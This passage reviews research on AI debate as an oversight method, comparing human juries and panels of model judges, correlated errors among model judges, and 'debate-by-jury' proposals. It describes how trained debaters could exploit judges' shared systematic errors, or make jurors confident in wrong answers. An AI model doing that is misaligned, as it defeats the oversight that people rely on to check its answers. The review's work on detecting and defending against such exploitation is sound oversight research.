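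Less than half of this improvement came from voting. The groups came from three experiments with 324 people, about 48% of whom were right before the debate and 59% after it. Majority voting therefore added about four percentage points to accuracy after the debate. Before the debate, it seems to have reduced accuracy by about five points, as the formula predicts when most people are wrong. The comparison is rough because the researchers put only 216 of the 324 people into groups.

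The members' initial beliefs mattered more than the method of combining their votes. After the debate, the majority vote was right 83.3% of the time in groups where most members had started with a true general belief, and 41.7% of the time, up from 19.4% before it, in groups where most had started with a false one. A developer can't choose jurors who hold true beliefs without already knowing which beliefs are true.

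Discussion didn't help. In one experiment, 127 people talked in small groups for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, 105 people each discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

### Panels of model judges

Carro and colleagues also built panels of three or seven AI judges. Uniform panels used only Claude Sonnet 4, while diverse panels drew judges from five models and gave them invented personal backgrounds. Each judge's instructions gave it a true or false belief about the topic, and in half of the panels, most judges held the false belief. Accuracy near 50% is therefore largely a result of the design, and changes in accuracy are more informative than its level.

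With majority voting, the accuracy of uniform panels of three rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 52.5% to 55.3%. Neither increase was significant, and panels of seven were not significantly more accurate. When the researchers required the judges to agree, deliberation lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Deliberation did help the diverse panels of seven, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. But their accuracy had been 61.3% before they read the debate, so about half of the increase only made up for an earlier drop.

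The researchers then looked at judges who were outnumbered after the debate, and counted how many changed their answer during deliberation.

| Panel | Outnumbered judges who gave up a right answer | Outnumbered judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven judges, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

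In uniform panels, judges with the right answer gave way more often than those with the wrong one, even though in panels of three they were slightly more confident. In diverse panels, judges with the wrong answer gave way more often. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive among similar judges, which would count against the idea that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

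The evidence for this is limited. The difference between uniform and diverse panels was statistically significant only with seven judges. The false beliefs may also have taken hold more firmly than the true ones, even though the researchers introduced both in the same way. Because the diverse panels varied both the models and the personal backgrounds, the experiment can't show which mattered.

Different models can make the same mistakes. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small models on an easier task than judging a debate, in which the judges could compare each answer with a reference solution. Of the ten possible juries of three drawn from the five best judges, the best was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. If the models' errors were independent, three judges of that quality would be right about 97% of the time. Some of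 the shared errors may be faults in the automatic marking, which would make every judge look wrong at once, but the researchers expected few of these.

Laddha and colleagues also let three models criticise each other's verdicts over several rounds. Every such group was less accurate than its best member alone. The researchers think a bare verdict of right or wrong gives the models little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread.

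Copies of the same model provide even less variety. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation ρ between the errors of such copies, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the copies always err together. It was between 0.944 and 0.972 for Qwen3 models on one test, and between 0.664 and 0.706 for MiniMax models. A standard formula shows how little extra copies then add. In terms of random variation, K judges are worth only

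K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As K grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so an unlimited number of Qwen3 copies would be worth at most 1.06 independent judges. For MiniMax the limit is about 1.5. Panels that mixed different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

### Debate by jury

The UK AI Security Institute has studied juries as a defence against debaters who exploit a judge's systematic errors. In a talk at Cambridge, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) proposed "debate-by-jury", in which several people judge each debate. Voudouris called it a partial remedy, because a jury corrects its members' individual errors but can amplify the errors they share.

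Under the majority formula, a jury is harder to fool than a single judge with a trick that sways fewer than half of people, but easier to fool with one that sways more than half. If three jurors are chosen at random and swayed independently, a trick that works on 40% of people wins over a majority of them 35.2% of the time, and one that works on 60% does so 64.8% of the time. Training against a jury would therefore push debaters towards tricks that fool most people.

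According to Carro and colleagues' summary, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that diverse juries might reduce the danger from systematic errors. The paper leaves open how to calibrate jurors' confidence, how to make juries diverse, whether jurors should deliberate and whether to combine people with AI judges.

Carro and colleagues' results are relevant to all four questions, but only for debaters who had not trained against the jury and who argued for assigned statements. Voudouris and his co-authors stress that a jury has to withstand the worst claims debaters can find.

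### Choosing jurors whose mistakes differ

A developer could test many potential judges on questions with known answers and combine those whose errors overlap least. Laddha and colleagues point out that this requires knowing which cases each judge gets wrong, and nobody knows that once the judges are in use. Overlap on test questions may also poorly predict the overlap on questions that trained debaters have sought out.

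Disagreement among judges is easier to measure, since it doesn't require an answer key, but it can just mean that some judges are worse than others. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, all independently. The majority is right only 79% of the time, so the best judge would do better alone.

Giving more weight to confident judges could help, as it seemed to in the human groups. When Carro and colleagues pooled people who had judged debates, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with at least 85% confidence. But the jump in confidence after consultancy shows that a persuasive speaker can raise confidence without improving accuracy. Debaters trained against a weighted vote could learn to make jurors feel certain of wrong answers.

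The judges could also see different evidence. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* combined the verdicts a single judge gave on different random parts of an image. Debate was barely more accurate than these combined verdicts. Showing copies of a language model different parts of a debate might make them err in different ways, but a judge who sees only part of a long argument could miss the step that matters.

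A developer could also draw jurors at random from a large pool, as courts do, and keep some of them out of training. Debaters would then have to find arguments that work on most of the pool instead of on a few familiar judges. If the training jurors became much easier to persuade than the reserved ones, the developer would know that the debaters had learned to exploit them, though this comparison wouldn't reveal a weakness that both groups share.

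The developer can look for such weaknesses in the questions that trained debaters bring to the jury. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that the debaters' behaviour reveals which questions these are. The discussion below the post suggests giving some questions to teams with more expertise and more time. If such a team often overrules the jury on one kind of question, the developer has found a shared error without an answer key. This works only if the better-equipped team can answer the questions and doesn't share the jury's mistake.
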